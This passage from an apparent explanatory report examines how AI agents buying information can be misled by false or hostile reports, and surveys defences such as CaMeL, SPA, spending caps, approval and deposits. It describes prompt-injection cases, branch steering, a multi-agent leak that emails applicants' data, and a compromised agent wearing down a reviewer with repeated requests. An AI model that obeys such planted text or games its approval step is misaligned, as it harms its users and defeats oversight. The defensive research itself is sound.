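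The researchers tested twelve models and measured the effect on the firms' profits with an index, where 0 is the profit expected from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit from setting prices jointly. Commentary had larger effects than format or order. One sentence about weakening demand lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other firms' agents reacted to the altered prices, so the effect spread to firms whose own information was unaltered.

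In tests on three small open models, neutral sentences had much less effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. When the researchers deleted the sentence about demand before the agent read it, Haiku's index returned to 0.59, but GPT-4o's recovered only to 0.08.

That sentence makes a claim about demand, so it is more than presentation. Demand in the simulation never changed, and the agents already had the figures that determined it, so they had no good reason to respond. In a real market, such a claim might be true and useful.

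Changing the format or order of information is a better test of presentation, but the evidence is weaker. Listing the firms by price lowered GPT-4o's index from 0.61 to −0.06, but the results varied widely between runs. Changing the number format raised the index for Llama-8B, a small open model, by 1.28 on average. However, without any attack, the same model's index was −1.19 in one set of runs and 0.79 in another, a larger difference of 1.98. Some of the format changes also altered how many decimal places the agent saw.

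The manufacturer could have software remove the seller's comments and put all failure rates into one standard table before its agent reads them. This would limit the influence of wording and order, but it wouldn't catch false numbers. It would have little downside, though it might remove a useful warning about how the seller tested the parts.

### Having several agents read the report

Another precaution is to have several agents examine the report before one of them decides. Wang and Saxena tried this on eight stocks, again using GPT-4o-mini:

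| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false information |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to a coordinator, who briefs the trader | 9% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false claim to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. In the hierarchy with a coordinator, the claim appeared in at least one agent's output every time. But the coordinator weighed it against the other analysts' assessments and the real market indicators, so the trader received a cautious summary.

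Hu and colleagues also found that debate made teams more likely to be wrong when the misleading sentence was true. They started with half the teams wrong, and after debate 59.5% were wrong. Every agent had read the same misleading sentence, so the discussion gave them no new evidence to correct the mistake.

The hierarchy's success may not carry over to bought information. Its analysts could compare the false claim with real prices and indicators, whereas the manufacturer's agents would have only the quotes and the report. Wang and Saxena tested the hierarchy's normal behaviour with ordinary news, which doesn't show how it would respond to a true report of an arrest. A hierarchy that discounts every surprising claim could lead the manufacturer to ignore an honest report that supplier B's parts are dangerous.

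## Limiting what bought text can make an agent do

Filters and training make a model less likely to obey instructions planted in a report, but an agent that buys enough reports will probably still obey one eventually. A developer can instead assume that every bought report is hostile and will fool the model that reads it, and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little damage.

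### From marked text to labelled values

The mildest measure is to mark bought text as untrusted. *Spotlighting*, for example, puts markers around everything a tool returns, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 simulated tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-4o in 28% of attempts with the markers and 38% without them. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 the rate fell from 12% to 4%, but for the open model Llama 3.3 it rose slightly. Newer models may do better, but the basic weakness of marking is that the model still reads the planted instructions and has the tools to carry them out.

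A stronger design gives those two jobs to different models. In the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a *quarantined* model reads the report but has no tools. It returns its answer in a fixed form, such as one number per supplier. A *privileged* model calls the tools but never receives the report. An instruction planted in the report can at worst make the quarantined model fill in the form wrongly, provided the fields are too narrow to hold an instruction, such as a number between 0 and 100. A comments field could pass the instruction on to any model that later reads it.

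The privileged model can also write its whole plan before the agent buys anything. The bought numbers may then determine which of the planned steps the agent takes, but they can't add a new one. Security researchers call this *control-flow integrity*.

A fixed plan can still do harm if one of its steps is to pay whatever account is listed in the report. The user wanted a payment, but the seller chooses who gets it. *Information-flow control* addresses this by labeling every value with its source. Before a sensitive action, software checks the labels of the values involved and blocks the action if any came from a source that isn't allowed to influence it.

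### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, combines all of these measures except marking. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model extracts the values that the plan asks for from outside text.
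- The *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results. The privileged model never sees what it stores.
- The labels, which CaMeL calls *capabilities*, record the sources of each value and who may read it.
- The *policies* are short functions that examine a tool call and the labels of its inputs, then allow or deny it.

In one example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Someone who plants an instruction in the channel can't add a step to this plan. They might get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's, but a policy can block the note because the address came from an untrusted source.

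The same policy would block the note if the address were really Bob's, which helps explain why CaMeL completes fewer tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel accounts, with malicious instructions planted in what the tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. A rival design that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes completed 59. The rival's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. Li and colleagues say CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo is still high.

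Some of the disagreement may come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. But fixing the plan in advance reduces task completion even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 industrial-equipment tasks with no policies in force. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

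### The failure-rate report under this design

For the manufacturer, the privileged model might write this plan:

1. Take the three suppliers' names, quotes and bank details from the manufacturer's own records.
2. Buy one failure-rate report for at most five cents.
3. Have the quarantined model fill in a field called "failure rate" for each supplier, with a number between 0 and 100 or "not found".
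4. Add $5,000 to each quote for every percentage point of failures, and choose the supplier with the lowest total.
5. Draft an order to that supplier, using the bank details from step 1.

A hostile seller could still write anything it liked in the report, but most of it would have no effect:

| What the seller writes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A demand to pay a different account | The quarantined model can't pay anyone, and a policy accepts bank details only from the manufacturer's records |
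| An offer of a "full" report for $40 | The plan contains only one purchase |
| A request to email the quotes | The quarantined model has no email tool and never sees the quotes |
| Advice to consult this seller first in future | The plan has no step that writes to memory |
| A failure rate of 1% for supplier B, when the real rate is 2% | The false number goes into the field |

Suppose supplier A quotes $100,000 and 1% of its parts fail, while B quotes $98,000 and 2% fail. Supplier C costs more than either. If each percentage point of failures adds $5,000, A's total is $105,000 and B's is $108,000, so the manufacturer should choose A. But if the report falsely gives B a failure rate of 1%, B's total falls to $103,000 and B wins the order, even though every step followed the plan and every check passed.

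In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack *branch steering*, because false data steers the agent down a path that its plan allows. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it. To defend against this, they had to rely on checks that can fail, such as asking a second model to look at the same screen. This check wouldn't catch a false number in a bought report if the second model read the same report.

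Narrow fields can also hide an honest mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents that couldn't get the requested data sometimes returned data for other equipment or another period, and the fixed plan continued unchanged. A seller with no figures for the manufacturer's part might likewise send figures for a similar one. The manufacturer can add fields for the part number and test dates, and have the software compare them with the request. This would catch a careless seller but not a dishonest one, who would enter values that match the request.

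### Keeping the labels attached

Labels protect the buyer only while they stay with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a team of agents can lose the labels even when every agent runs CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction and passed the contents to a coordinating agent, which treated them as data. The coordinator then included a summary of the contents in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction as part of that request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

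The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate channels to the next, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. With 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the second channel lowered the average score by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so these attacks are too weak to show how much CaMeL adds for the newest models. For those models, CaMeL limits the damage from attacks that nobody has tried yet.

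Garby and colleagues found that labels can also go missing inside CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a plan sets a note to "high", then changes it to "low" if a quote is under $100,000. Otherwise, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the note as confidential, even though the unchanged note reveals that the quote is at least $100,000. They built a system that prevents such leaks, and a computer-checked proof covers everything except what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent, RANDORI, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

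CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the agent is about to make it. An agent could therefore pay for several reports before a policy blocks the order they were meant to support. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software tests every path the plan could take against rules such as "no order without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan before the agent spends anything.

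### Labels that last between tasks

An agent with a lasting memory needs to keep the labels from one task to the next, because a planted instruction that it saves can influence later tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores each result with its label and a short description. When the agent plans a later task, the planning model sees only the description, which that model wrote before the agent bought anything. The agent retrieves the stored result only when it runs the plan, and the result still has its original label.

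SPA gives each value two labels, one for confidentiality (*C*) and one for integrity (*I*), meaning how far the agent can trust where it came from. When a value depends on several others, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A value *v* may go into a tool *f* only if

*C*(*v*) ≤ *C*(*f*) and *I*(*v*) ≥ *I*(*f*),

where *C*(*f*) is the most confidential data that the tool may receive and *I*(*f*) is the least trustworthy input it will accept. The first condition keeps the manufacturer's quotes out of a request to an unknown seller. The second keeps an account number from a bought report out of a payment.

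The rule also applies to decisions. If the plan orders from B only when B has the lowest total, the order depends on the bought failure rate and takes on its low integrity. If the ordering tool accepts only trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan. The bought failure rate then couldn't affect the choice of supplier, whether it was true or false, so the manufacturer would have no reason to buy the report.

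The manufacturer could let the ordering tool accept untrusted inputs. But SPA sets one requirement for all of a tool's inputs, so a plan that took the bank details from the report would also pass. Girrens and Wang suggest, as future work, setting a separate requirement for each input and adding a way to raise a value's integrity after an explicit check. Such a check would still need evidence that the failure rate was true.

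They tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five linked requests, using a small model, GPT-5.4-nano:

| Setting | Tasks completed, single requests | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, linked requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan fixed first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
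| Label checks, and sellers' listings hidden from the planning model | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

On single requests, the label checks stopped the only four of 949 attacks that still succeeded without them, but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The attacks were mostly planted orders, which a fixed plan already handles well, so they did little to test the labels' main purpose of stopping false values from reaching sensitive actions. They were also a weak test of memory, since only 0.6% succeeded even when Girrens and Wang let the planning model read stored values directly.

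The last row shows the drawback of protecting the agent from misleading listings. The planning model describes the tools it needs without seeing which ones exist, and software then looks for real tools that match. The software failed to find a match in about three-quarters of the runs.

### Spending caps and approval

A spending cap is much simpler, and it works even if the report has fooled the agent, because the wallet software enforces it. Base's example software checks the limits before it signs a payment and refuses any currency or blockchain that the developer has not approved. Base advises developers to keep one running total across all of an agent's processes. Otherwise ten copies of the agent, each with a $1 cap, could spend $10. A developer could also limit the number of purchases per task.

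An agent can ask its user to approve actions that a cap doesn't cover, such as sending an email, but people get tired of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

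A developer can reduce how often an agent asks for approval by letting it work freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and requiring approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox helps only if the developer has set it up correctly.

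An agent can also get a harmful request approved by asking repeatedly, even if the reviewer never tires. If a reviewer misses 5% of harmful requests, an agent that makes 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved. In a simulation without reviewer fatigue in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a compromised agent using this tactic got a severe action past the reviewer in 92.6% of runs. Automatically refusing everything after a fixed number of requests limits the risk. With a limit of two, the chance in the example falls to just under 10%.

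Approval is least useful when the user relies on an explanation from an agent that has been misled. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models decide whether to approve agents' actions. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description, and 98% when separate software described the action from the actual tool call. With the software's descriptions, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a human would notice an attack.

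An accurate description of the order would protect the manufacturer from paying the wrong account. It would not reveal that B's reported failure rate was false, because the supplier, price and bank details in the order would all be correct. The request for approval could also state that the choice depends on a five-cent report from an unknown seller, and that A would be the better choice if B's failure rate were above 1.4%. The user could then decide whether to check the reported rate.

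### When research has to change the plan

The main objection to fixed plans is that research often turns up something unexpected. The failure-rate report might mention that A has moved to a new factory, and a good researcher would then look for figures from that factory. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so they wrote 60 tasks that all do. Each also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source that the agent needs to follow. These are their results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5:

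| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Spotlighting | 55–58% | 4–28% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30–37% | 1–3% |
| Progent, which updates the agent's permissions as it works | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's score of zero is expected, because the tasks were chosen for being impossible to plan fully in advance, and it is little evidence of how CaMeL would handle routine purchases. DRIFT is a more encouraging compromise. It stopped most of the attacks, and the agent still completed more than half of the tasks it could complete without a defense. But the attacks came from a standard template, and a seller that had studied DRIFT might get more of them through.

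Foerster and colleagues reply that a planner can anticipate more than one might expect. Their plans for operating a computer contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Agents using these plans kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance, on a score that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The manufacturer's plan could similarly include a second purchase in case the first report has no figure for one of the suppliers, but it could include a search for the new factory's figures only if the planner had thought of that possibility.

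Another option is to let the agent replan freely but give it little power to do harm. A research agent could have a wallet with two dollars in it, no email and no access to the quotes. It could follow any lead it found, then pass one number per supplier to a second agent with a fixed plan. An instruction planted in a report could make the research agent waste the two dollars, but the agent could not reach the quotes or the manufacturer's bank account. The first seller could still influence where the research agent went next. If the seller's report recommended another service that the same person secretly ran, the agent might buy a second report there and find that the two figures agreed.

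## Deposits, independent checks and signatures

Choosing sellers carefully and limiting what an agent can do both reduce the harm from a false report, but they don't make lying expensive. On x402, a seller keeps its five cents whatever it delivers. A market could require sellers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone proved they had lied.

### How much a seller must stand to lose

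A deposit *D* adds to the future profit *V* that a seller loses if someone proves it lied. If *g* is its gain from the lie and *q* the probability of proof, honesty pays when

*q*(*D* + *V*) ≥ *g*.

Suppose a lie is worth $50 to the seller and buyers catch 2% of such lies. To deter it, the seller must have at least $50/0.02, or $2,500, at stake, even if the report sells for one cent. The required stake rises with the amount someone would pay to change the buyer's decision. If supplier B offers $1,000 for a false failure rate, the seller needs $50,000 at stake. A buyer could demand a larger deposit before a larger decision, but the seller would then learn how valuable the answer is.

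The risk of losing future profit may do little to deter a seller who can start again under a new name, so the deposit may have to provide most of the deterrence. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that a good record also attracts more valuable business, so the gain from cheating can grow along with the future profit the seller risks losing.

One deposit may also have to cover many lies. Suppose a seller with a $2,500 deposit and no future profit to protect gains $50 by lying to each of 100 buyers, or $5,000 in total. The chance that at least one buyer proves a lie is 87%, but the expected loss is only about $2,170, so lying is still profitable. Whoever holds the deposit would need to reserve part of it for each sale, as Bazaar does with credit.

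Deposits also cost honest sellers money. At 4% interest, a $2,500 deposit costs $100 a year, more than most of the sellers that Ling and colleagues found on Base had ever earned. Mistakes by the checker cost even more. If it wrongly condemns one honest report in a thousand, the seller loses an average of $2.50 per report in forfeited deposits, fifty times the report's price. Ramji and colleagues add that both sides would have to agree on the deposit rules before trading.

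Catching more lies reduces the amount a seller has to put at stake. If buyers caught half of all lies instead of 2%, a seller who could gain $50 by lying would have to put $100 at stake.

### Ways to catch a false report

When a seller's product is the result of a computation, anyone with the same program and data can run it again. A developer in Ethereum's discussion of ERC-8004 describes how to settle a dispute without repeating the whole computation. The two sides divide it into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and divide that part again. Eleven rounds can narrow four billion steps to one, which is easy to check. The winner collects both sides' bonds and the buyer's payment. This procedure could prove that a seller had miscalculated a failure rate from its test records, but not that it had invented the records.

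Asking a second seller the same question costs the manufacturer another five cents. If the two failure rates differ, at least one is wrong, though the agent can't tell which. Matching rates could still be false, because the same person may have written both answers. The agent could also ask the first seller again from a wallet that nobody can link to the manufacturer. A seller that tailored its lie to one customer might give the second wallet a different answer.

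A buyer can also plant questions whose answers it already knows. If a seller lies at random in 1% of its answers, 299 planted questions, costing about $15, give a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. But a bribed service would lie only about supplier B, and perhaps only to buyers that seem ready to order. The planted questions must therefore be about B's parts and seem to come from a real customer, and whoever asks them must already have tested those parts.

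Those tests are the main expense. If a laboratory charges $2,000 per test, a manufacturer that checks one report in fifty spends an average of $40 on testing for each five-cent report. A trade association could pay for the tests once and use them to check every seller, as long as the results stayed secret.

### Paying raters for honest ratings

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a way to reward honest ratings when nobody can check them. In this method, called *peer prediction*, the operator of a rating system treats each rating as a forecast of another rater's rating and pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast was.

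Suppose half of all sellers are careful. Buyers who test a report find it accurate 90% of the time if the seller is careful and 30% of the time if the seller is not. A buyer whose report was accurate should expect a 75% chance that the next buyer will find the seller accurate, and a buyer whose report was inaccurate should expect a 37.5% chance. The operator converts each rating into its forecast *p* and pays 1 − (*x* − *p*)² dollars, where *x* is 1 if the next buyer says "accurate" and 0 otherwise.

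| First buyer's rating | Payment if the second says "accurate" | Payment if the second says "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | 94 cents | 44 cents |
| "Inaccurate" | 61 cents | 86 cents |

If the second buyer is honest, a buyer who found an error can expect about 77 cents for reporting it and 63 cents for hiding it. A buyer who found none can also expect more for telling the truth.

The method fails when raters collude. If both agree in advance to say "accurate", each receives 94 cents every time, while honest raters average 79 cents. A seller with forty wallets could use them to rate its own information "accurate" and collect these rewards.

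Peer prediction also depends on raters finding something out for themselves. If several buyers believe the same false failure rate, they will rate the report as accurate, and the operator will pay them for agreeing. The operator also needs good estimates of the percentages in the example, which would be hard to get in a market with so few established sellers.

### Escrow and paid evaluators

A buyer could instead pay an independent evaluator to check the report before the seller gets its money. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for doing this with *escrow*, in which a program on a blockchain holds the payment. The standard, also called EIP-8183, is still a draft. For the failure-rate report, it would work like this:

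1. The manufacturer's agent creates a job that names the seller, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. They agree on a price, and the agent puts five cents into escrow.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished report, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator approves the report, which releases the money to the seller, or rejects it, which returns the money to the buyer. If the deadline passes before either happens, the buyer can get a refund.

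The escrow protects the buyer from a seller that delivers nothing, but it does little to deter lying. It holds only the buyer's payment, so a seller caught lying loses five cents and perhaps some future business. Crapis and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and the standard provides no appeal. The buyer can act as its own evaluator, but it could then read an honest report, reject it and take its money back.

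Another problem is that the example software can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price only if the evaluator approves the work. Even a 10% fee on a five-cent report would be half a cent, too little to pay for any testing. Evaluators can charge separately, but Ramji and colleagues report that these fees and minimums, such as $1.00, far exceed the typical x402 payment of one cent.

Software can do some of the checking more cheaply. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes an evaluator that sends the work to three models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. In one test, two approved the work and the third found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected it. Three models could confirm that a failure-rate report covers the right part, but none of them has tested the part.

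Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that evaluators may share models, sources, prompts or tools, which would lead them to make the same errors.

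Sun and colleagues also assessed how well 12 systems and standards for agent commerce prevent the acceptance of work that doesn't meet the buyer's requirements. None fully prevented it. Seven offered protection that was limited or depended on extra conditions, such as trusting particular parties, and five had no established protection.

Evaluators could put down deposits too. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion suggests choosing evaluators at random, with better odds for those with larger deposits, so that the buyer cannot pick a friendly one. The deterrence condition then applies to the evaluator as well. If supplier B can offer the evaluator a $1,000 bribe, the evaluator's deposit has to be large enough to make refusing worthwhile, and someone has to be able to catch it if it accepts.

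### Public records of independent checks

The validation registry in ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, is meant to record independent checks of agents' work. An agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, who responds with a score from 0 to 100. The seller of the failure-rate report could therefore choose its own validator. The draft leaves rewards and penalties for validators to whoever runs the checks.

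According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), the registry was running only on test networks in April while its developers finished the process for attested hardware. Xiong and colleagues had still seen no launch on the main networks by 13 May. The registry may have launched since, but 0G Labs (2026) named only the identity and reputation registries when it announced in July that ERC-8004 was live on its network. Some companies have not waited for the official registry. Nillion (2026), for example, launched its own validation service for ERC-8004 agents in February.

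A proposed extension, *ERC-8294*, would replace the single validator with a group, because one validator could take a bribe or collude with the agent it is checking. A buyer could choose how many validators to use and the minimum number of separate operators they must come from. Each validator would sign its response, and the network would combine the responses into one record.

The signatures prove which responses are in the record, but not that the record is complete. If four validators approve a report and a fifth finds a false figure, whoever assembles the record could leave out the fifth response. One suggested remedy is to select validators by a rule that anyone can repeat, so that a missing response is obvious.

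### Buying better evidence in stages

*Paying to Know* proposes a market in which agents buy evidence in stages and spend more only if the product still looks promising. Its main example is an agent looking for a used car under £9,000:

| Evidence | Source | Illustrative price |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, mileage and garages from the service history | Seller | £0.25 |
| Invoice hashes, diagnostic codes, and tyre and brake measurements | Seller | £1.50 |
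| Checks for theft, unpaid finance, write-offs and suspicious mileage | Registries, lenders or insurers | A small fee |
| Deposit towards an inspection of the car | Independent inspector | £20 |

The agent stops as soon as it finds a serious problem, which limits spending on bad cars. Most of the later evidence comes from parties that don't profit from selling the car. That independence matters because the deterrence condition can require a very large deposit. If hiding a crash adds £1,000 to the price and buyers prove one such lie in ten, the seller needs £10,000 at stake, more than the car is worth. A modestly priced inspection would be more practical.

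The market would also include paid reviewers, who would lose reputation and future income if they turned out to be wrong. This could work well when mistakes show up quickly, as when a car breaks down a month after the sale. But a supplier's failure rate may take years to become clear, and by then the reviewer may have left the market.

*Paying to Know* acknowledges many ways the market could go wrong. Sellers, reviewers and data vendors could collude, or post deposits under several identities to support fake reviews. Sellers could withhold unfavourable evidence or use an agent's questions to work out how much its owner would pay. Large companies might be able to afford more evidence than small honest ones. The proposal is a position paper with no experiment, and it leaves open whether its incentives would still work if participants colluded.

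### What signatures and attested hardware prove

*Provenance* is verifiable evidence of who produced a piece of content and whether anyone altered it. The simplest kind is a digital signature. The seller signs the failure-rate report with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text, though the report may still be false.

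Signatures can still help prove a lie. Suppose the manufacturer uses two wallets to request the failure rate for the same part and test period, and the seller signs two different answers. Anyone can see that at least one report is wrong without testing any parts, and whoever holds the seller's deposit could take it on that basis. The seller can avoid this by giving every buyer the same false rate.

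*Attested hardware* provides evidence about the program that handled the content. The program runs in an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that the computer's operator can't read or change. The hardware also issues a signed statement containing a hash of the program. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, use this to seal the routers that can otherwise rewrite an agent's commands. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

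1. Software on the buyer's side asks the enclave for its signed statement.
2. It compares the hash with that of the published program, which anyone can inspect.
3. If they match, it sends the agent's request in a form that only the enclave can read.
4. The enclave passes the request to an approved model provider and returns the reply unchanged.

The router's operator still handles accounts and billing, and can see details such as the length and timing of messages, but not their content. In tests, four kinds of malicious-router attack succeeded with an ordinary router but failed with AEGIS. AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request.

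The hardware shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so the guarantee depends on someone having checked the program. Xie and colleagues kept the protected part to 851 lines to make inspection easier. When they planted ten violations of its security rules in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Xie and colleagues did not consider physical attacks on the enclave, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

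AEGIS also assumes that the model provider is honest, and it protects whatever the provider sends. A seller of failure rates is in the provider's position, so a similar system would deliver a false report unaltered.

Other kinds of proof have related limits. A comment in Ethereum's ERC-8004 discussion distinguishes attested hardware from *web proofs*, which show that data came from a particular website, and from *zkML*, which lets anyone verify that a model ran a particular computation. A dishonest seller could work around each of them:

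| Evidence | What it proves | What the seller could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this exact text | Sign a false failure rate |
| Web proof | The data came from a particular website | Publish the false rate on its own website |
| Attested hardware | A particular program ran in an enclave | Give the program invented test records |
| zkML proof | A particular model produced this output | Give the model invented test records |

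For some purchases, such as the price of a share on a particular exchange, a web proof of where the information came from is almost enough. But a failure rate depends on what happened to physical parts, so the manufacturer has to trust whoever tested them. The most useful signature on the report would come from a laboratory that the manufacturer already knows, and that would lose far more if caught signing a false report than supplier B could offer it to sign one.

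## How far bought information should change an agent's mind

The manufacturer will often have no report signed by a laboratory it knows, only one from an unknown seller who may be lying. Its agent then has to decide how much weight to give the seller's figure. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the agent can estimate how likely the seller is to be honest, and some useful limits if it can't.

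This version of the supplier example keeps the same quotes and the same $5,000 cost for each percentage point of failures. The manufacturer knows from past orders that supplier A's failure rate is 1%, but B's could be either 1.2% or 2%. Choosing B saves $1,000 if its rate is 1.2% and loses $3,000 if it is 2%. Before buying any information, the manufacturer thinks there is a 20% chance that B's rate is 1.2%. The five-cent report gives B's rate as 1.2%.

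### What one report is worth

The *odds* of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies these odds by the probability of getting the bought report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Let *h* be the probability that the seller is honest, and *a* the probability that an honest seller's figure is right. A dishonest seller always gives the figure it wants the buyer to believe, which here is 1.2%. If the claim is true, the report comes either from an honest seller that got it right or from a dishonest one, with a total probability of *ha* + 1 − *h*. If the claim is false, it comes from an honest seller that made a mistake or from a dishonest one. The factor is therefore

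(*ha* + 1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *h*).

With *h* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.28, or about 3.3. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. A reader who assumed the seller was honest would use a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and reach 69%.

A more careful report can't close this gap. Even if an honest seller were always right (*a* = 1), the factor would be 1/(1 − *h*), which is 5 when *h* is 0.8. Only evidence about the seller's honesty can raise this maximum. The agent Wang and Saxena tested was swayed by named sources and an urgent tone, which are not evidence of honesty.

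The report should also lower the agent's trust in the seller. A dishonest seller was certain to give the lower rate, while an honest one had a 26% chance of doing so. The probability that the seller is honest therefore falls from 80% to 51%.

If the report had given the higher rate, it could not have come from a seller working for B. The factor would then be (1 − *a*)/*a*, or 1/9, and the agent's belief in the lower rate would fall below 3%. The agent should give a report full weight when a dishonest seller would have written the opposite, but it has to know which way the seller would lie. A seller secretly working for A would also give the higher rate.

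### When several reports agree

Suppose the agent buys three reports and all of them give the lower rate. If the sellers and their tests are independent, the factors multiply, and 3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 is about 35. If one person secretly controls all three, there is only one chance of dishonesty to consider. Even if that person, when honest, runs three separate tests, the factor is only

(*ha*³ + 1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *a*)³ + 1 − *h*) = 0.7832/0.2008, or about 3.9.

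The sellers might also be independent but pass on the results of the same test, so that one laboratory error misleads every honest seller.

| Who is behind the reports | Factor | Belief in the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, one report | 3.3 | 45% |
| One hidden controller, three reports | 3.9 | 49% |
| Three independent sellers, all using one test | 8.4 | 68% |
| Three independent sellers, each with its own test | 35 | 90% |

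The second and third reports from a hidden controller raise the belief by only four points. A reader who trusted all three sellers completely would be more than 99% sure.

Copied and independent reports can look exactly alike. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule based only on the content of reports can always handle both correctly. Suppose two reports agree that a claim is true, each report is right 70% of the time, and the buyer initially thought the claim was 50% likely. The buyer should now consider it 70% likely if one report is a copy of the other, but 84.5% likely if they are independent. Any single answer is wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases. The buyer therefore needs information about where the reports came from, but Bara notes that sellers have a reason to falsify it.

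A buyer can also overcount evidence from its own agents. If several of them read the same document, averaging their readings reduces the reading errors but not the document's own error. When the document's error has variance *σ*² and each reading adds an independent error with variance *ν*², the average of *m* readings has an error variance of *σ*² + *ν*²/*m*, which never falls below *σ*².

In more than 20,000 calls, Bara had a small language model estimate invented companies' revenue from short memos. Ranges calculated by treating 32 readings of one memo as independent should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time, but did so only 26% of the time. With 16 readings, each of a different memo, the ranges contained it 93% of the time.

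### How sure the buyer must be

Let *G* be what the manufacturer gains by choosing B if the claim is true, and *L* what it loses if the claim is false. At a belief of *p*, choosing B pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

Here *L* is $3,000 and *G* is $1,000, so the manufacturer should choose B only if it is more than 75% sure of the lower rate. Three independent reports would justify 90% confidence, so it should order from B, but if all three came from one hidden controller, they would justify only 49%, and it should stay with A.

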